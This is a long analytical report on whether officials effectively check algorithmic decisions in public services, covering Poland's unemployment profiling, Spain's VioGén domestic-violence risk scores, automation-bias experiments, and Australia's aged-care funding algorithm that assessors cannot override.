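Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014 with a rule-based system. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe its 24 questions, with fixed points for each answer. Eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. The software used the points to calculate the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness" and proposed one of three profiles.

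People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put set proportions of people in each group, so a correctly calculated profile could still be a poor guide to what a person needed.

A counsellor could change the proposed profile, but had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. According to the ministry's early figures, counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. Just under half of counsellors had ever changed one. Later research still put the share of changed profiles below 4 per cent.

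Counsellors rarely changed the results even though they were dissatisfied with them. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. It attributes the low rate of changes mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

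The workload figures make the first explanation plausible. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. Writing a justification would have taken up much of the time available for the next interview.

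Yet the count of changes understates how much the counsellors decided. They asked the questions in an open form and then chose the preset answer that seemed to fit, while the unemployed person could not see the options. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she recorded some homeless people's obstacle as "too much competition". Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person was put in the third profile whatever the score.

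*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives such workarounds as one reason why staff who were critical of the algorithm seldom corrected it openly. A counsellor who steers the answers gets the result she wants, and the log records an accepted recommendation. This may help or harm the jobseeker, but it leaves no reasons on file, so it is harder to challenge than an open override.

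A later study of the Polish tool, *How context matters* (2025), criticises explanations of over-reliance that consider only the limits of human attention. It lists policy, organisation, professional factors and technology as influences on whether staff can oversee a system. The job-centre evidence fits that account, since even a counsellor without automation bias would still have had four or five minutes and a warning on the screen.

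### A profile that was not a decision

Unemployed people had no separate right of appeal against their profile. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged this before the Constitutional Tribunal in 2016, along with the rule that let a minister determine how profiling worked. The commissioner argued that a profile could exclude someone from help that a job centre was offering to others. Because the profile was not an administrative decision, the job centre did not have to give reasons that a court could examine.

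According to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (2018), the government argued that an appeal would not work. The minister pointed out that an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded conversation, and that the person could always ask for a new profile. The speaker of the lower house of parliament called profiling a technical step that did not finally settle anyone's rights. So the state maintained that there was no decision to appeal against, even though a counsellor had formally chosen the profile. The Austrian job-seekers in the AMAS case had a similar problem.

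In its ruling, published in English as *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held unanimously that the constitution did not require a separate appeal. But it struck down the provision that left the profiling rules to a ministerial regulation, with effect 12 months after publication of the judgment. It held that rules of this kind about personal data belonged in a statute. In a follow-up decision, the Tribunal also told parliament and the minister about gaps in the profiling procedure that they needed to close.

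The government instead ended profiling in 2019. By then the state audit office had found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Responsibility fell on the institutions that had made the rules, which seems right because counsellors rarely used their power to change results. The ruling did much less for people who had missed out on training because of a wrong profile.

### Spain: a risk score for domestic violence

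When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer asks her a fixed series of questions and enters the answers into VioGén, a system in use since 2007 that rates the risk of further violence. San Martín Segura (2023) describes the method as actuarial, meaning it estimates risk from characteristics associated with violence in earlier cases. A psychologist who had long been in charge of VioGén called it a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the items that empirical studies link most strongly to repeat violence. By his description, the formula was fixed in advance, but he declined to disclose it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

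The officer then chooses from the protection measures set for that risk level. At the lowest levels, police occasionally make discreet checks on the woman. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the attacker's movements or guard her home. Judges can also use the result when considering a restraining order, so an error in the score may affect their decision as well as the officer's.

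Officers can raise the score if they see a greater risk, and AlgorithmWatch mentions no power to lower it. AlgorithmWatch traces the well-known 95 per cent acceptance figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the old result. If officers could only raise scores, the 95 per cent would also include cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

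*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the Spanish algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, concludes from the 95 per cent figure that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". That may be right, but in the rent example, officials who catch half of all errors produce the same percentage. The cases that ended badly would be better evidence.

About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times found, in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk.

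The 55 cases are alarming, but nobody can calculate the score's error rate from them without knowing how many women received each rating and were not attacked again. Police protection complicates the comparison further, because it may have kept some women with high scores from harm. The published figures also do not show what officers did in the 55 cases. It matters a great deal whether they noticed danger signs and left the score unchanged, or had no information beyond the answers that produced it.

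The interior ministry could investigate this, because it holds the records. It turned down Eticas's offers of a free internal audit, so Eticas worked from outside, partly by interviewing women who had used the system. The ministry then dismissed the findings because they rested on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007, according to a report by the newspaper elDiario.es on the AI Incident Database. The sample is too small to measure how VioGén performs nationally, but the ministry is poorly placed to criticise Eticas for having too little data, because it refused access to its own.

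In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The acceptance figure, the review of killings and the interviews all concern the earlier version, so they don't measure how officers use the current one.

### Time, information and incentives

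The Allegheny override rate covers only the cases with the strongest warning, while the Polish and Spanish rates cover all results, so the three groups of officials should not be ranked by these rates. The officials' working conditions are easier to compare and partly explain the differences.

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to look into the records behind a score helped Allegheny's screeners. Polish counsellors had a few minutes to conduct the interview, enter the answers and consider the result, often in a shared office. In Spain, the time available may matter less than what the officer can find out. A frightened woman may leave out a threat or play down an injury, and if the officer relies on her answers alone, this affects the officer's judgement as well as the score.

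In Allegheny, screeners could use the call and the county's records to assess the family without relying on the faulty calculation. Polish counsellors also learned facts that the software lacked, such as that someone was homeless, but the questionnaire had no place to record them. In Spain, the Eticas audit found that only 35 per cent of the women knew their risk score, so most could not help to check it.

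All three systems made it easier to accept a result than to change it. An Allegheny screener who wanted to close a "mandatory" case had to persuade a supervisor, who then shared responsibility for the choice. A Polish counsellor wrote a justification alone, for a ministry that might read it later. This difference may partly explain why screeners still overrode a third of the warnings, even though needing a supervisor's approval looks like the greater obstacle. In Spain, raising a score can commit the police to more protection work, while leaving it unchanged has no consequences for the officer unless the woman is attacked again.

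Allegheny's screeners also had the advantage of having learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would catch errors as well as they did. The tool is now ten years old, and many of the staff who use it have probably never done the job without it.

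## Experiments: whether people catch the errors of an algorithm

Agencies seldom know which of their software's recommendations were wrong, but experimenters can choose the errors. They show people a recommendation that is wrong, or that conflicts with other evidence, and count how many accept it.

### Advice from an algorithm or from an expert

In 2023, public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments, all conducted in the Netherlands. They tested for automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, and selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not.

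In the first experiment, 605 people made a decision about teachers. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result.

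This comparison answers a narrower question than the rent case raises. If 60 per cent of participants had followed a bad prediction from the algorithm and the same share had followed it from the expert, the experiment would have found no automation bias, even though most participants had ignored the contrary evidence. The result is reassuring for a department that replaces an expert's advice with software, but much less so for one that relies on officials to catch the software's errors.

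The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. In the rent case, an official with this bias might approve the refusal of a claimant with a foreign name but phone another claimant to ask about the savings. Her overall override rate might not reveal the bias.

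The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They showed no automation bias and, unlike the earlier participants, no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. The authority also used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

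That explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in their participants as well as their dates. Civil servants may have more practice than the general public at setting stereotypes aside, or may have guessed what the experiment was about. If the scandal does explain the result, its effect may fade as people forget it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that it is too soon to dismiss automation bias, because officials may trust algorithms more as they get used to them.

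In another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Officers who rely on their intuition in this way may well reject a faulty recommendation, but they are also likely to reject a sound one that would have corrected a prejudice.

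### A recommender that favoured men

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system they knew might discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money someone had lent them. The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left them out.

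Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system, that preference disappeared, and with the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce their bias based on nationality.

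The professionals often overrode the system. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Their choices still shifted in the direction of the system's bias, so their override rate would have made them look more independent than they were.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on algorithms, and that they overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices no more with AI than without it. A safer conclusion is that the fair system left their prejudices about as strong as before.

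The payment scheme also complicates the result. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either system than by using their own judgement. The generic system was about 91 per cent accurate, against 84.5 per cent for the fair one, so anyone who overrode it to be fairer risked losing money. The experiment therefore tests whether people will correct an unfair system when they may earn less by doing so, which is different from testing whether they notice that a savings account belongs to someone else.

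In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Officials may face a similar conflict when their employer wants files cleared quickly. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's announcement of the study, describes the aim as going beyond purely human checks on AI suggestions.

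### Caseworkers who gave up the right answer

The experiment closest to the work of a benefits office involved 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. They worked for non-profits that help people apply for food stamps and other support, and did not decide claims themselves. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw suggested answers, which appeared as if a chatbot were typing them. The researchers chose the suggestions beforehand so that between 24 and all 45 were correct, depending on the group.

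Caseworkers working alone got 49 per cent of the answers right. Those with chatbot suggestions averaged 70 per cent, and those with suggestions from the best chatbots, which were at least 96 per cent accurate, averaged 76 per cent. The suggestions helped, but caseworkers who copied every answer from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96 per cent, so their review of those chatbots' answers made the results worse.

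The caseworkers also missed most of the errors. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38 per cent correctly. Among caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion, accuracy was 18 percentage points lower, at about 20 per cent. On the easy questions, which about three-quarters of the control group got right, accuracy fell by roughly two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty. Many caseworkers evidently answered wrongly on questions they would have got right by themselves.

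The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Their years of experience made little difference to their scores. They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Someone who accepts seven suggestions in ten, whatever the chatbot's quality, will reject many correct answers from a good chatbot and accept many wrong ones from a bad one.

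The conditions probably made the caseworkers look less capable than they are. Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up, though at work they could have checked a policy manual. The caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third failed an attention check, but they did not score significantly lower than the rest. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

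Average results can hide the harm that wrong suggestions cause. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. The main result was a 40 per cent average improvement in accuracy. That average does not show how many clients, if any, were worse off because a caseworker who would have known the answer accepted a wrong one from the chatbot.

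### A tool that officials liked

Officials' opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to its effects. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with Colorado's labour department on a language model that suggests follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefit and for their former employers. Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide these claims, drafted questions for old cases, using the tool in alternate weeks. Senior staff and members of the department's quality team then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

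All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and none rated its draft questions as poor. But the reviewers found no significant difference in quality between drafts written with and without it. Average drafting time fell by four seconds, which could easily have been chance. Two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics produced better drafts with it, so it may help weaker staff most.

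A comparison with the department's old files would have made the model look much better. The reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31 per cent. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones, by 56 per cent to 26. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew they were in a trial. Any of these would also make officials who approve recommendations look better in a pilot than in everyday work.

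The Colorado trial shows that an agency needs a comparison group working without the software, at the same time and under the same conditions, before it can attribute an improvement to the software or the people using it. The trial did not test whether the adjudicators caught planted mistakes.

### What a run of correct answers does to attention

The Los Angeles caseworkers agreed with the chatbot about as often at the end of the test as at the beginning. But the test took only about half an hour, at a median of 37 seconds a question. Officials may use the same program for years, and their reliance on it could grow in that time.

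*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments on this longer-term effect. People relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think a question through. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the effect would matter in a public office. In other experiments, Spatola found that human expertise influenced people's judgements more than algorithmic expertise did. This is compatible with the Dutch finding that people did not follow an algorithm more readily than an expert.

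A four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supports the same conclusion. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* reports that 67 participants judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. According to MIT News, AI systems that gave direct answers were more likely to foster reliance. When the AI asked guided questions, participants tended to become better at detecting fakes on their own, even if this slowed them down at first. Judging news images is very different from assessing a rent claim, but an agency that picks whichever version of an AI system clears files fastest in a short pilot could end up with officials who are worse at noticing errors a year later.

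### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict. Dutch participants showed no automation bias, HR and banking professionals often ignored the AI, and caseworkers abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. The results differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from an expert, while Gosciak and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. People may follow bad advice too readily whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert, in which case both findings are right.

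The participants also had different information to check the recommendation against. The Dutch participants had contrary evidence in front of them, the police officers had their professional intuition, and the caseworkers had only their memory of complicated rules. The hotline screeners in Allegheny County, who caught many of the tool's errors, could look up a family's records themselves.

The experiments also differed in what counted as an error. A wrong answer about food stamps is wrong for everyone, but no single choice in the Commission's experiment was necessarily discriminatory. A manager may have good reasons to hire a particular man over a particular woman, so bias becomes visible only across many choices. An official reviewing one file at a time would have similar trouble noticing that a benefits model was unfair to a group.

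Some groups of people may also catch errors better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy questions, the West Point participants' odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's. The study does not show whether this came from training, selection or motivation. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, experience made little difference.

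The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. If so, a department cannot assume that reassuring results from an experiment on police officers apply to its own benefit staff.

### Remedies

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but their record is mixed. The Dutch police officers trusted the system no more when it gave explanations. The Commission's participants could see how the generic system treated gender and still moved toward its recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, reviews earlier research on people and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Spatola adds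 that people need a reason to make the effort to check.

By this measure, a rule-based system may be easier to supervise. The official in the rent case can check in a minute whose name is on a savings account, but checking several dozen ways in which a claim resembles past refusals may take longer than deciding the claim from scratch.

Gosciak and colleagues see some promise in showing caseworkers the exact policy passage behind a suggestion, but they had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy. They are more doubtful about warnings, which may make people distrust correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Confidence scores may not help when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

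Having officials decide before they see the recommendation has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the techniques that earlier studies found to reduce over-reliance, because it makes people think about the case first. In the rent case, the official would read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation. But she would then do most of the work that the department bought the software to save. A Polish counsellor with five minutes for a profiling interview would hardly have had time for this. The police officers' preference for advice that confirmed their intuition suggests that the official might also cling to a wrong first impression.

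*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested another approach, a method that chooses which parts of an AI-written analysis to show someone deciding whether to accept a prediction. The method made people significantly more accurate at predicting incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Those were laboratory tasks with known answers, and an agency would have to find out whether the method also works on real claims.

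Agencies could also require officials to give reasons when they agree with a recommendation. This would remove the extra burden that IPIC and the Polish profiling system placed on disagreement. A reason such as "the claimant confirmed that the account is hers" would also show that the official had checked. But busy staff might copy the software's wording or paste in the same sentence every time. Neither the Los Angeles caseworkers nor the Commission's participants had to justify each agreement, so those experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

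### What an agency would have to measure

Before claiming that its approvers are an effective check, an agency would need to know how often officials override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones, the two rates in the earlier rent example. It could estimate them by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the software's recommendations. The sample would have to be large, because the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that officials override, can be measured only on wrong outputs. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 100 of them. Staff would therefore have to decide about 1,000 claims again if one recommendation in ten is wrong, as in the rent example, and about 10,000 if one in a hundred is wrong.

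Planting errors would need far fewer cases. The agency could put recommendations it knows to be wrong into officials' ordinary work and intercept the results before they reach a claimant. The errors should resemble those the system makes, such as attributing a mother's savings to her daughter. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following incorrect advice from missing a problem the system failed to flag, so the test should include both. Planted errors should also be rare. In the Los Angeles experiment, some caseworkers saw 21 wrong suggestions out of 45, whereas an official who sees one a month has little reason to stay alert.

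The agency also needs to know what officials would have decided without the software. *From Text to Trust* calculated how often people who had not seen the AI's recommendations would have made the same errors. Suppose 50 per cent of officials approve a wrong refusal planted as a test, but 30 per cent of those working without the software refuse the same claim. The recommendation accounts for only 20 of the 50 percentage points. Changes to the screen or the workload would be more relevant to those 20 points, while better training on the benefit rules might help with the other 30.

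The agency should collect all these figures under normal working conditions and repeat the tests after officials have used the system for some months. It should also compare results for different groups of claimants, since selective adherence can be invisible in an overall average. It should measure the harm errors cause as well as count them, because wrongly refusing to pay someone's rent may matter more than paying a small sum by mistake.

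The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills shows that an agency can run a controlled comparison in a live service. They randomly assigned each household to a group the first time it came up during the trial and kept it there if someone reported it again. Social workers never saw scores for families in the control group, so the researchers could compare decisions made with and without the tool. To judge its approvers as well, an agency could record what the software would have recommended in every case and compare those recommendations with independent decisions. If the approved decisions contain at least as many errors as the software's recommendations alone, and do at least as much harm, the approvers are not an effective check.

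## Australia's aged-care assessments: assessors who cannot change the result

Testing whether officials catch a program's errors is worthwhile only if they can act on what they find. In Australia, the staff who assess older people for government-funded help at home mostly cannot correct the errors they find. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set each person's level of funding, and assessors may not change it even if they are sure it is clinically wrong. Legally, however, a human still makes the decision.

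### From the interview to a funding level

The Support at Home program pays for help such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that people can stay out of residential care for longer. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Officials told a Senate hearing that an assessment could take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that assessors did about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026). One algorithm then uses the answers to assign the applicant a funding level, and another determines how urgently they need the money.

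According to emails and talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the funding algorithm starts from what the person can do, then takes into account how far her existing help meets her needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complicated than others with similar abilities and support. Assessors can also use 11 clinically validated tests within the form, and the results inform the outcome.

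The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm rules-based. That fits the first two layers, because the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell them out. But an official noted in October 2025 that the third layer consists of regression equations, which the Rules do not contain. The IAT therefore appears to combine fixed rules with a statistical component like the one behind the Austrian job-centre score.

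The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The priority category affects how long people wait for that funding. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026, people in the urgent category received funding within a month, while those with medium priority waited five to six months and those with standard priority seven to eight. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

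Assessors can describe a person's circumstances in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use these fields, so details recorded only there do not affect the funding level. Officials told the Senate that the fields still help assessors write a support plan once the funding level is known.

### A decision-maker with nothing to decide

After the interview, an official called an assessment delegate approves the person's access to funded services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and decides that person's classification level under section 78. The classification decision must follow criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reads rule 81-10 as so prescriptive that a delegate cannot approve any ongoing level of home support except the one the algorithm produces.

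At the hearing reported by The Medical Republic, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for. "They're basically handed information, and they can't change it, but they're the decision maker," he said. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the algorithm's outcome was not the assessor's decision; the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person.

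On this account, human judgement applies to what goes into the algorithm. An assessor who wrongly records that a man can shower without help may cost him thousands of dollars a year. If a delegate discovers such a mistake after the decision, she can request a correction within 42 days. But if every answer is right and the resulting level still makes no clinical sense, there is no error for her to correct. The department could not tell the hearing how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

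Under the IAT, a named office-holder therefore still has formal authority over each classification, and the applicant has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing for a review. But no one present at the assessment can any longer correct a wrong result. The delegate is not much better able to explain the result, since she can say which answers the assessor entered but would need the equations to say how much each one counted.

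The rule against fettering is unlikely to help the applicant because, on the department's reading, the delegate has no discretion to protect, unlike the housing minister in *Lavender*. The people who wrote the Rules and the formula settled the level of home support in advance. The department also says that the delegate makes the decision, so it doesn't need a deeming provision, like those discussed after *Pintarich*, to supply a human decision-maker.

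In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), an opposition senator, questioned where the ban on overrides came from. He sits on the committee that scrutinises delegated legislation, and the Rules had come before it. He found the ban on page 37 of a user guide and pointed out that rule 81-10 does not mention overriding.

A rule that places anyone who meets certain criteria at a certain level can exclude overrides without mentioning them. This argument is harder to make about the third layer, because a delegate cannot work out from the Rules alone what the regression equations will produce. If the Rules did leave delegates some choice, a manual forbidding them to use it might fetter their discretion. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

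### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing the IAT in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released its report. The consultants mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding assessments. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it affect funding directly. Their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and they expected further testing to inform that choice.

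They also found gaps. Assessors had used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3 per cent of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Yet in 2025 officials prepared an answer for anyone who asked how the algorithm could be known to be right without assessors' clinical judgement. They began it by citing the "over 22,000 assessments" behind the algorithm.

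Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate hearing that the decision to use an algorithm went through the normal budget process for 2024-25. He said the decision to remove the override was "made by government". He did not identify a minister in either answer. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had promised assessors an override in early guidance, but it was removed before the tool went live.

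Assessment organisations learned the details late. On 14 October 2025, officials were still agreeing on "dot points on override" by email. On 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to issue an updated manual and telephone the organisations about it. Assessors could now override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They were not allowed to use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, for example.

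The department presents this as a clarification in its talking points. But officials expected a question beginning, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". They also expected to be asked whether assessors can override the result for First Nations people. The prepared answer is no, with advice to consider culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

The override button remained in the software. An assessor who pressed it had to enter a reason, as Home Office caseworkers do when they reject an IPIC recommendation, but no reason would justify a different level of home support. The department planned to monitor use of the button and raise any breaches of the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so an organisation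 has good reason to ensure its assessors follow the guidance.

### The argument for consistency

The government mainly argues that assessors used to treat similar people differently. In an opening statement to the hearing, quoted by The Medical Republic, Pugh said people with similar clinical needs had received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25 assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of the old Home Care packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in age and health might explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

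Inconsistent assessments also harm people the assessor never meets. Funding is limited, and at the end of June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. If one assessor gives an applicant more than she needs, someone with a stricter assessor may wait longer. A fixed formula can at least give two people with the same recorded needs the same money, and if the formula is wrong, the department can correct it for everyone. The experiments with caseworkers also give some support to the government's position, since caseworkers who were free to depart from good advice rejected much of it.

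Pugh cited A$4 billion in unspent Home Care money as evidence that some people had received more than they needed. This is less persuasive, because a shortage of providers could also have left money unspent under the old program. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae blamed providers' limited capacity when questioned in Parliament about a A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

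The formula's results are also only as consistent as the answers that assessors enter. One assessor may record that a woman can cook for herself because she says so on the phone, while another visits and sees that she has stopped using the stove. An assessor who cannot override the result has even more reason than the Polish job-centre counsellors had to choose answers that produce the result she wants.

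A consistent tool can also make the same mistake about everyone in a similar position. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can deteriorate very quickly, after the IAT had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Liao reports that the minister had said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". If assessors had been able to override the priority and record why, the department might have noticed the fault sooner from a cluster of similar reasons.

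The consistency argument is strongest against returning to the old discretion. It is much weaker against an override that requires a clinical reason and that the department audits, because auditors could see whether some regions or assessors used it far more than others. An override would cost money if assessors used it mainly to raise funding, but low classifications have costs too. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the IAT, co-payments and rising service prices among the program features that too often speed up people's decline and send them into residential care or hospital. The Inspector-General warned that this could put unsustainable pressure on the aged-care budget.

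### What the review figures show

People who disagree with a classification can ask the department to reconsider it. The department received 989 requests in seven months under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. By early June 2026 it had finalised 606 of them. The table uses the figures Liao reports.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
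| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed on review, it changed 132 (59 per cent). This high rate suggests that many of the people who pursued a review had good grounds, but it does not mean that 59 per cent of all assessments are wrong.

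People ask for a review because they think something has gone wrong, so their cases are likely to contain more errors than the rest. They are also unlikely to complain about getting too much money, so the figures are a poor guide to how often that happens. The 59 per cent excludes people who withdrew, some of whom may have had a strong case but no energy to pursue it.

The number of changed decisions is not a reliable estimate of the error rate either. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25. At that pace, they would have done about 117,000 in the seven months to June, and the 132 changes would be roughly 0.1 per cent of them. That figure would equal the error rate only if everyone with a wrong result had asked for a review and the department had already decided every request. Many applicants are frail, and few can tell from a funding level how the algorithm reached it.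 The true rate could be far above 0.1 per cent and still be far below 59 per cent.

The department also changed a smaller share of decisions early on. When Pugh gave evidence to the Senate, it had finalised 181 requests and changed 24 decisions (13 per cent). It finalised another 425 requests between then and early June, and changed 108 decisions (25 per cent). Reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions, or the simpler cases may have come first.

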